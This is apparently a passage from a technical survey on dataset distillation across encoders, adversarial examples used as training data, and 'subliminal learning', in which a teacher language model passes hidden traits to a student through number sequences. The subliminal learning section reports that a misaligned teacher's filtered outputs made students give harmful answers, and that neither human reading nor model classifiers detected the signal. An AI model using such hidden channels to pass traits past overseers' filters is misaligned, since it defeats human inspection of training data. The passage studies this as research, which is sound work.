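Cazenavette and colleagues measured how well images distilled with one encoder transfer to another by giving each ImageNet test image the label of its nearest distilled image in the second encoder's feature space. For every source encoder, ranking the three target encoders by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by alignment with the source. Across all 12 pairs, the correlation between accuracy and alignment is 0.83. But alignment is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why normalised accuracy is 95.5 from DINO-v2 to EVA-02 and 86.1 the other way. EVA-02 and DINO-v2 are also almost equally aligned with MoCo-v3 (0.30 and 0.31), yet images from EVA-02 score 70.2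 on MoCo-v3 and images from DINO-v2 score 91.7. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that better encoders produce images that transfer better.

A later method shows that alignment between encoders isn't enough. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLP-DD, which solves exactly for the best linear classifier on the synthetic images, as KIP and FRePo do, then changes the images to lower that classifier's loss on real ones. CLP-DD optimises ordinary pixels with light cropping and noise. It was tested on the same four encoders, so the alignments are the same.

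The home advantage $h$ defined earlier makes the methods easy to compare, because like alignment it has one value per pair. These values, in points, follow from the published ImageNet-100 accuracies at one image per class:

| Pair | Alignment | Centroid photographs | Linear gradient matching | CLP-DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MoCo-v3 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 20.6 | 35.5 |
| CLIP, DINO-v2 | 0.21 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 33.9 |
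| CLIP, EVA-02 | 0.26 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 30.2 |
| EVA-02, MoCo-v3 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 11.2 | 34.5 |
| DINO-v2, MoCo-v3 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 32.0 |
| DINO-v2, EVA-02 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 32.9 |

With linear gradient matching, the home advantage mostly falls as alignment rises. With CLP-DD, it is above 30 points for every pair, and alignment makes almost no difference. Images that CLP-DD makes for DINO-v2 give 89.2% accuracy on that encoder but an average of 50.9% on the other three. In all 12 cross-encoder pairs, CLP-DD's images do worse than one random photograph per class. Alignment measures how similarly two encoders arrange ordinary images, so it probably predicts transfer only for distilled images that the encoders process roughly as they process photographs.

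Free pixels can't fully explain CLP-DD's poor transfer, because linear gradient matching without its pyramid still averaged 74.5% on unseen encoders with images distilled using DINO-v2. The outer loss also matters. When Peng and colleagues replaced their classification loss with squared error, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on DINO-v2 and by 13.4 points on the other encoders. They also adapted FRePo to a frozen DINO-v2, and its images scored 86.3% on DINO-v2 and 46.7% on the other encoders. FRePo had transferred well between networks trained from scratch, possibly because it used a pool of changing networks, which a single frozen encoder rules out.

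Generating the images is another way to keep them close to photographs. *Self-Supervised Representation-Guided Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) steers a diffusion model first towards a real image typical of its group, and then towards features that separate the classes in a pretrained encoder. It also reports transfer to other encoders.

### Image–text pairs

In image–text retrieval, a model must find the picture that matches a caption, or the caption that matches a picture, using one encoder for images and another for text. LoRS, a 2024 method, applies trajectory matching to image–text pairs and also learns how well each synthetic image fits each synthetic text.

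In *Multimodal Dataset Distillation via Phased Teacher Models*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used LoRS to distill image-text pairs with the image encoder NFNet and the text encoder BERT, then replaced one encoder at a time. The score is the average of six recall figures, three for finding text from an image and three for finding an image from text. Each figure is the percentage of queries whose correct match is in the top one, five or ten results.

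| Image encoder | Text encoder | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet | BERT | 34.3 |
| NFNet | DistilBERT | 26.7 |
| RegNet | BERT | 17.0 |

Replacing BERT lowers the score by 7.6 points and replacing NFNet lowers it by 17.3, about half. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, so its features are probably unusually similar to BERT's. RegNet and NFNet are both convolutional networks, but neither was trained to imitate the other.

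The two replacements also test different things because, in Guo and colleagues' standard set-up, BERT stays frozen under a small trainable layer, while NFNet starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet and keeps training. The synthetic images therefore have to guide changes throughout the image encoder, which is closer to the trajectory matching of earlier sections than to fitting a linear classifier.

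The paper doesn't name the dataset for this comparison, but the scores are close to its results for 500 pairs from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. In those results, NFNet and BERT average 13.3 when trained on 500 random real pairs and 54.7 when trained on all the real data. If the comparison uses that set-up, RegNet gains little from distillation. However, the paper gives no score for RegNet on real pairs or on pairs distilled with it, so some of the 17-point drop may come from RegNet being worse at the task.

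### What pretraining changes

A randomly initialized network has to learn its features from the distilled images, and networks of different designs may learn different features. A frozen pretrained encoder already has its features, so the images are only needed to train a classifier to separate the classes. The same images can therefore work for two encoders that share no weights, provided both encoders place the images similarly relative to the classes.

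These four encoders share useful features, since it hardly matters which of them chose the centroid photographs. Xia and colleagues found more direct evidence using a classifier trained on DINO-v2's features for all the real images. They used 100 distilled images only to fit a linear map from another encoder's features to DINO-v2's. The ready-made classifier then reached 82.1% on CLIP, 88.8% on EVA-02 and 80.6% on MoCo-v3, while training a new classifier on the same distilled images gave 78.6%, 86.2% and 80.5%. The ready-made classifier brings in knowledge of the real data, as ELF's features did, but it would be useless if a simple map could not translate between the encoders.

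Encoders with different architectures could also share features, since neither the linear classifier nor the alignment measure requires them to have the same layers. There is less evidence that they do. All four vision encoders are transformers of the same size, and the clearest change of architecture, from NFNet to RegNet, gave the worst transfer in its table. Testing the images made for DINO-v2 on a frozen, pretrained convolutional encoder would separate the effect of architecture from that of further training.

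## Adversarial examples as training data for other networks

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it. The change is usually too small for people to notice. It is computed from one network's gradients, as the pixels of a distilled image are, but it often makes other networks misclassify the image too, including networks with a different architecture. This is called adversarial transfer.

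To make network $C$ see image $x$ as class $t$, an attacker looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_C(x', t),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C(x',t)$ is the network's loss when the label is $t$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that lowers this loss, and pulls the image back within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original whenever it strays too far. The weights stay fixed throughout. A typical limit for CIFAR-10 is a total (Euclidean) distance of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, that changes each one by 0.009, or about two brightness levels out of 255.

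Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013 and found that they also fooled networks with other architectures or with separately sampled training data. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow then treated this transfer as a security problem, since an attacker who cannot see a network's weights can compute adversarial examples on a substitute network. Researchers at first mostly attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. But if they were accidents of one network's training, it is hard to see why a separately trained network would make the same mistakes.

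### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change something real. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if

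$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is also positive, which means that it still helps after the worst small change $\delta$ to each image. The shape of a dog's ears would pass this test. A faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of dogs might not, because a small change could reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both.

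To test whether such non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, used it to alter every training image towards a target class $t$, and labelled each altered image $t$. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They then trained new networks from scratch on only these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

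They chose the target classes in two ways. With random labels, what people can see in an image says almost nothing about its label. With shifted labels, every class moves to the next one in the list, so the visible content predicts the label perfectly but teaches the wrong answer for the test. Accuracies are in percent:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
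| Altered, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, and 118 of the 203 are dogs. If the test images are spread evenly over the original classes, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

A known weakness of the random-label result is that the attack can also shift visible features slightly towards the new label. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove the correlation between the label and the feature's original value, but every image labelled "cat" has still moved slightly towards cat, and a network can learn from that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage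 points of an 88% accuracy.

Shifted labels rule this out, because they tie the visible features strongly to the wrong class, and a small change can't reverse that. The network trained on shifted labels gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%, so it relied more on the signal that people can't see than on the visible features.

Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a robust source network, which had been trained on adversarial examples with correct labels so that it would stop using non-robust features. Networks trained on images altered with this source network gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the shifted class 65.5% of the time. Altering and relabelling the images therefore produces the effect only if the source network uses non-robust features.

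### Other architectures

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with ResNet-50. They also measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the shifted-label images were also fooled more often. The same pattern appeared when they counted an attack as successful only if the second network predicted the intended wrong class.

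They infer that ResNet-50 had learned real patterns that occur more often in some classes than in others. Other networks trained on the same kind of photographs learn many of the same patterns. This would explain why an alteration that imitates one of these patterns also fools those networks, and why they can learn the pattern from altered images and then use it to classify unaltered ones. Five architectures are a small sample for a correlation, but the mislabelled-data result doesn't depend on that correlation.

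In a related experiment, each training image started as a random photograph, which was changed until its last-layer features in ResNet-50 matched those of a second photograph. It was then given the second photograph's label, though it still looked mostly like the first. Networks trained on these images reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and networks of other architectures gave the same results. Matching features inside a single network can thus produce training data that works for other networks, at least when every real photograph has its own synthetic counterpart.

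*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) objected that the altered pixels might not be needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, had it label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained on those unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace also had a network trained on MNIST digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing with those labels recognised digits with 91.0% accuracy. Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the network that chose them, and that the mislabelled-data experiment is an indirect form of knowledge distillation.

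In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team largely accept this description but deny that it is a rival explanation. Their experiments work even when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying the source network's weights. It must be learning the features the source used. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and a new network could learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake.

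### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18, $f$, as the target and ten more, $f_i$, from other random starting weights. The attack then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathcal{L}_{f_i}(x', y).$$

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps the other ten predicting the true class $y$. Any change that would fool networks in general raises the second term, so the changes that remain affect only $f$.

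Nakkiran tested these images on a newly trained ResNet-18, then repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. The per-pixel limit here is 8/255 for each value, and the limit on total distance is 2.5. All figures are percentages:

| Limit and method | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Trained network gives true class | Trained network gives shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel, ordinary PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
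| Per pixel, Nakkiran's method | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Total distance, ordinary PGD | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Total distance, Nakkiran's method | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's images fool the target network almost every time but almost never fool a new network that differs only in its random seed. A network trained on these images learns to match the visible content to its shifted label, and learns nothing that helps with the real task. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this answers part of Wallace's argument. The labels here also match the source network's predictions, yet a new network trained on the images doesn't recover what the source learned.

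With ordinary PGD and the per-pixel limit, Nakkiran's trained network mostly followed the visible content, whereas the network of Ilyas and colleagues mostly followed the hidden signal. How strongly a network relies on non-robust features evidently depends on details of the attack and the training, but a network can clearly learn something from them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% for images made by Nakkiran's method.

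Adversarial examples can arise even when the data have no brittle features. Nakkiran made a dataset of all-black and all-white squares with slight pixel noise, and mislabelled a tenth of them. A simple classifier could tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its answer for almost every test image.

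Engstrom and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and say they never meant to rule out bugs. They add that Nakkiran's images fit the trend across architectures, since the images don't fool other networks and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images.

### How common the network-specific kind is

Nakkiran had to construct these examples deliberately, so they might be rare in practice. Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary PGD finds similar examples. They attacked one ResNet-50 and compared the predictions of four others, trained the same way from different seeds, on the original and altered images. They call an adversarial example a bug if it barely changes the other networks' average prediction.

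The share of bugs falls sharply as the alteration gets larger. Among successful attacks on CIFAR-10, the share that moved the other networks by less than a tenth of the normal distance between the two classes was 64% at a per-pixel limit of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The least visible alterations were the most specific to one network, while at 8/255 PGD nearly always found features that the networks share.

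Bugs are also fragile under data augmentation. Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial examples with the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the attacked network had seen in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false class 95% of the time, while 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the true class. Distilled images show a similar pattern. Removing augmentation from linear gradient matching reduced accuracy far more on unseen encoders than on the encoder used to make the images. In both cases, random changes to the image seem to remove signals that only one network can use.

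All four comparison networks are ResNet-50s, like the attacked network, so some of the features counted as shared here might be specific to that architecture.

### Other training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the hidden features are less general than the mislabelled-data experiment suggests, because earlier tests used only networks trained to predict labels. They rebuilt the feature-matched datasets of Ilyas and colleagues and trained networks on them in three other ways: contrastive learning (matching views of one image, as MoCo-v3 does), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches, as EVA-02 does) and diffusion. They then used a linear classifier to measure how useful each network's features were.

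Li and colleagues report accuracy as a fraction of what the same training method achieves on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on images containing only non-robust features scored 0.433 with contrastive learning and 0.307 with the worst of the four methods. Networks trained on images made with a robust network scored at least 0.791 with every method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training.

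How well adversarial examples transfer between networks depends more on the training method than on the architecture. They transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that had all been trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. A pattern that helps three different architectures classify new photographs is a real property of those photographs, even if it is of little use to a network that learns by filling in missing patches. But given the results, the claim that such patterns transfer between networks should be limited to networks that learn in a similar way.

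### Attacks on pixels and attacks on internal features

Two networks can give the same answers while storing information differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) use this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. A network can be written as $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its list of internal features and $w$ its final weights. For any invertible matrix $Q$, a second network with features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}w$ computes the same function, so every change to the pixels has the same effect on both outputs.

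A change $\delta$ made directly to the internal features adds $w\cdot\delta$ to the first network's output and $w\cdot Q\delta$ to the second's. Suppose there are two features, and the first network outputs the first of them. The second network computes the same output but stores the features in the opposite order. Adding 1 to the first stored number then raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. If $Q$ is a random rotation of $H$ features, the best attack on the first network is as likely to lower the second network's output as to raise it, and its average effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of its effect on the first. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18, that is 3.5%.

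Gupta and colleagues tested this with ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on the networks used to compute them. Changes to an inner layer worked well on the original networks but mostly failed on new ones. They occasionally worked on new networks when made at the first layer, where the networks have had the least chance to diverge.

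Attacks on internal features did transfer between language models fine-tuned from the same model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. Attacks computed on one version consistently worked on others. The internal features of any two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

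Real networks don't compute identical functions, so the proof doesn't explain why separately trained networks respond alike to odd pixel patterns. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. An attacker can then shift one feature by changing many others slightly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on artificial data that let them control the overlap. As different networks arranged their features more similarly, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They argue that correlations in the data shape the arrangement, so networks trained on similar data have similar weaknesses.

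In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extend the idea to the mislabelled images. They suggest that each alteration activates a mixture of useful features that a new network can learn from, but they don't test this interpretation. Their experiments concern robustness, and they could vary the amount of superposition directly only in toy models.

### Invisible signals and network-specific signals

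Whether people can see a signal doesn't determine whether it works in only one network. Ordinary PGD and Nakkiran's method produced alterations under the same size limit, but 82.5% of the PGD alterations fooled a new network, compared with only 1.7% of Nakkiran's. The noise-like digits that Wang and colleagues distilled for one set of starting weights also look meaningless, as do number sequences that carry a teacher model's traits, but their appearance doesn't show which other networks they would affect.

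We also can't tell from ordinary-looking pictures whether a dataset depends on the network that made it. A network with new starting weights learned from Wallace's clothing pictures with digit labels. One version of SecDD also used ordinary pictures, but fitted their labels to one set of starting weights.

An adversarial image can also fool two networks equally but train them differently. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second stores one feature at twice the size and gives it half the weight. Any adversarial image fools both equally. However, one training step on the final weights with the same image changes the second network's output four times as much through that feature, because the feature's doubled size doubles both the weight update and the effect of that update on the output for a test image.

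A distilled set depends on such effects much more than the mislabelled images do, because its few images have to change the weights a lot. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on 50,000 images, in which the same faint patterns recur with the same labels thousands of times. With random labels, these networks reached 63.3% accuracy, close to the 65.3% that ConvNet reaches with 100 images distilled by trajectory matching. The signal that transfers better between networks therefore took 500 times as many images to reach about the same accuracy.

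## Hidden traits passed between models with a shared base

Language models can also learn from signals that people cannot see. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that prefers owls can write lists of numbers that make another copy of the same model prefer owls too. In these experiments, the first to show the effect, the signals worked almost only when the model that wrote the data and the model that learned from it had started from the same weights.

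The teacher produces these numbers by answering requests, and the student trains on the answers. This is a form of knowledge distillation. Unlike distilled images, the numbers are not optimised, and there is no attempt to make the dataset small.

### Owls in number sequences

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model from OpenAI. To make a teacher, Cloud and colleagues gave the model a standing instruction that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then asked it to continue sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 answers. They filtered out every answer that broke a strict numbers-only format, between 23% and 38% of them depending on which favourite the teacher was given, and kept a random 10,000 of the rest.

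They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these 10,000 answers, without the instruction, and asked this student about its favourite animal in many wordings. They also trained a control student on the same number of answers that GPT-4.1 nano gave without the instruction. The control is needed because fine-tuning on any data can shift a model's answers to open-ended questions, as *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out.

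The students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the journal version of the paper. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found a larger effect with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, their student chose "cat" in 91.1% of 2,000 answers. The model chose it in 3.1% before fine-tuning and the control student in 2.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers did not by itself increase the preference for cats.

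The effect is less reliable than these figures suggest. GPT-4.1 nano teachers passed a preference for sequoias to their students through numbers but not through code. Cloud and colleagues said in an online discussion that they had failed to transmit wealth-seeking behaviour, and that a student trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher might also come to like other birds more.

### Misalignment with the same filter

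Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, a model that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. They had made it by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. Besides enforcing the number format, they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave unethical and dangerous answers more often.

They also had the misaligned teacher write out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. Students trained on this text became misaligned, while students trained on reasoning from several aligned teachers did not. This version is closer to the practice of AI companies, which often train models on other models' reasoning after filtering it for quality.

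In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud and colleagues looked for such references by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify the data, and giving a model examples in its prompt to learn from. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell them apart better than chance.

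The order of the numbers seems to matter, since the effect largely disappeared when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each answer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as something like a random network, which need not turn similar meanings into similar outputs. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that order matters much less in some small models. They replaced every number in the answers with one drawn independently at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect in three versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, but only 5–36% in four larger OLMo models. So a teacher's preference can show up partly as a slight increase in how often it uses certain numbers, which a filter would not normally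 remove.

### Which pairs of models transmit traits

Changing the student model gives better evidence that the filter didn't let ordinary hints about owls through. If the numbers contained such hints, a different language model should also be able to pick them up.

Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. Preferences also did not reliably pass between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Differences in how models divide text may explain the Qwen2.5 result, since Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits and the GPT models apparently do not. They cannot explain the failures among the three GPT models, which all divide text in the same way.

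GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the exception, since each acquired animal preferences from the other's numbers. Cloud and colleagues think this is because the two models started from the same weights, whereas GPT-4.1 mini and nano did not. They cite an interview in which an OpenAI developer said that the full-sized GPT-4.1 reused an older pretrained model. The developer apparently did not name GPT-4o, so the shared origin is only a plausible inference about a closed model. If it is right, the result fits the pattern that traits pass between models with a shared base, and it would explain why GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano did not pass on preferences despite their shared name.

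Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning requires a shared base. Their tests can rule out a large effect between different models but not a small one, because some pairs had only five runs, each with a different animal. Tang and colleagues later found transfer, usually much weaker, between models with different starting weights and even different architectures.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) repeated the test with a skill instead of a preference. The teacher, a Qwen3.6 model fine-tuned to count letters in words, wrote answers to 11,000 general instructions. A student with the same base became better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the base model's 26.6%. Nemotron-3-Nano, which has a different base, did not improve after training on the teacher's answers. It could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

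### Why imitation cannot point away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about neural networks in general. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on.

The argument is short for squared error. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after a small change $\Delta$ that gave it the trait. Let $f(\theta)$ list the outputs of a network with weights $\theta$ on all the inputs used for imitation, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. For small $\Delta$, the teacher's outputs are

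$$f(\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx f(\theta_0) + J\Delta .$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to lower $\tfrac12\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0+\Delta)\rVert^2$. The gradient of this loss at $\theta_0$ is $J^{\top}\big(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_0+\Delta)\big)$, in which the two copies of $f(\theta_0)$ cancel and leave $-J^{\top}J\Delta$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore moves the student by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top}J\Delta .$$

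Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, describe this expression as the core of the theorem. Its inner product with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The squared length is zero only when $J\Delta = 0$, meaning that, to a first approximation, the teacher's change did not affect its outputs on the imitation inputs.

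To connect this to a trait, suppose the teacher got $\Delta$ from one gradient step of size $\eta_T$ on some trait loss $\ell$, such as its loss on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl". Then $\Delta = -\eta_T\nabla\ell$, and the student's imitation step changes its own trait loss by about

$$\nabla\ell^{\top}\delta = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

The student gets better at the sentence, or at least no worse, without having seen it.

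A linear model with two weights shows why the student's trait always shifts in the same direction as the teacher's. Suppose the trait is a high output for the input $(1,0)$, and the teacher has raised its first weight by 0.1. The student trains only on the input $(1,1)$, where the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than its own. With a step size of 0.5, the student's weights change by $0.5 \times 0.1 \times (1,1) = (0.05, 0.05)$, which raises its output for the trait input by 0.05.

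If the student trains on $(-1,1)$ instead, the teacher's output is 0.1 lower than the student's, and the step is $0.5 \times (-0.1) \times (-1,1) = (0.05, -0.05)$. The first weight again rises by 0.05, because the minus sign in the input affects both the output difference and the weight update, and so cancels. On $(0,1)$, the teacher and student give the same output, so the student's weights don't change.

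### Where the proof fails for different starting weights

Suppose the student has the same architecture but starts at other weights, $\phi_0$. Write $J_T$ for the derivatives at the teacher's starting weights and $J_S$ for those at the student's. The student's step is now

$$\delta = \eta\, J_S^{\top}\big(f(\theta_0) - f(\phi_0) + J_T\Delta\big).$$

The cancellation no longer happens because the two networks already gave different outputs before the teacher acquired its trait. Much of the student's step therefore copies that difference, which is unrelated to owls. Even if the starting outputs agreed, the inner product with $\Delta$ would be $\eta\,(J_S\Delta)^{\top}(J_T\Delta)$. This is an inner product of two different vectors rather than a squared length, so it can be positive, negative or close to zero.

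The neural tangent kernel, introduced earlier for KIP, gives the same result in another form. Take a network with one output, a trait input $a$ and an imitation input $b$. When the teacher trains on $a$, its output on $b$ changes in proportion to its kernel value $K_T(a,b)$. When the student then imitates the teacher on $b$, its output on $a$ changes in proportion to $K_S(a,b)$. The teacher's training therefore changes the student's output on $a$ in proportion to the product $K_T(a,b)\,K_S(a,b)$. If the two networks share starting weights, the product is a square, so it can't be negative and the student can't move away from the trait. If their starting weights differ, the product can have either sign, and imitating a teacher trained to favor owls may make the student favor them more or less. Li and colleagues base their explanation on a matrix version of this product.

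When the two models have different architectures, as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 do, the inner product isn't defined, because the models have different lists of weights. The proof then gives no reason to expect the right sign, but it doesn't rule out a trait passing between them.

(Images distilled for one set of starting weights also exploit a known $\theta_0$, which is why a single synthetic point could be enough in the linear case.)

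### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the shared-start condition in a small network that classifies MNIST digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that correspond to no digit. The teacher learns to classify real digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's original random weights and learns to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It can then classify handwritten digits, although it never trained on digit images, labels or digit outputs.

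In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and three extra outputs. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy on the test digits, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li and colleagues varied the conditions in a network with one hidden layer:

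| Student | Accuracy on digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2 |
| Different starting weights | 9.5 |
| No training | 8.4 |
| Same start, only the weights of the extra outputs train | 8.4 |
| Same start, only the hidden layer trains | 73.1 |

The fourth row had to match the third, because the weights of the extra outputs do not affect the digit outputs. The last row is more informative, because this student's digit outputs still have their original random weights. All its ability to classify digits therefore comes from changes to the hidden layer.

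This also helps explain why the student needs the same starting weights as the teacher. The teacher's hidden layer learned to work with a set of random output weights that the student shares. A student with different starting weights would have to reorganise its hidden layer to suit different output weights, and the teacher's extra outputs contain no information about those.

Li and colleagues found that noise worked better than real digits as the imitation input. They suggest that noise activates the hidden units in more varied ways, so more of the teacher's change shows up in its outputs. In the theorem, $J\Delta$ depends on the inputs, and inputs that look relevant do not necessarily make it large.

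### Beyond one small step

The theorem does not specify the size of the effect. A student that moves a millionth of the distance towards its teacher satisfies it. In the online discussion, Cloud and colleagues note that their proof contains a formula for the size, but using it requires the gradients of teacher and student on the imitation data. They also say they would not have predicted their experimental results from the theorem alone.

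Zhang and Chen's experiments show how small the effect can be even when teacher and student start from the same network. They trained a base network on both MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, then continued training a copy with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. A student that started from the base network learned to match this teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. Small convolutional students learned almost none of the swap. A plain network with four hidden units made the swap about 41% as often as its teacher, and wider plain networks learned less of it. The teachers' weights had changed considerably, but little of that change showed in how they classified digits.

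Real training also takes thousands of steps. After the first one, the student has moved away from $\theta_0$, so $J$ has changed and the guarantee no longer holds. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the imitation gradient with the gradient that would improve digit classification at every step of the MNIST experiment. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). The student apparently learns digits because this very slight alignment adds up over many steps.

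To test this, they removed the part of each imitation gradient that helped with digits. The student's digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before. The test is somewhat one-sided, because they left the gradient unchanged on steps where it hurt digit classification. Still, it shows that a student can imitate the teacher's outputs just as well without acquiring the teacher's ability to classify digits.

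If the teacher moves too far from the shared weights, the approximation behind the theorem no longer holds. In Zhang and Chen's version of the noise experiment, students improved at first as the teacher's learning rate rose, because the teacher had learned more, but got worse at still higher rates.

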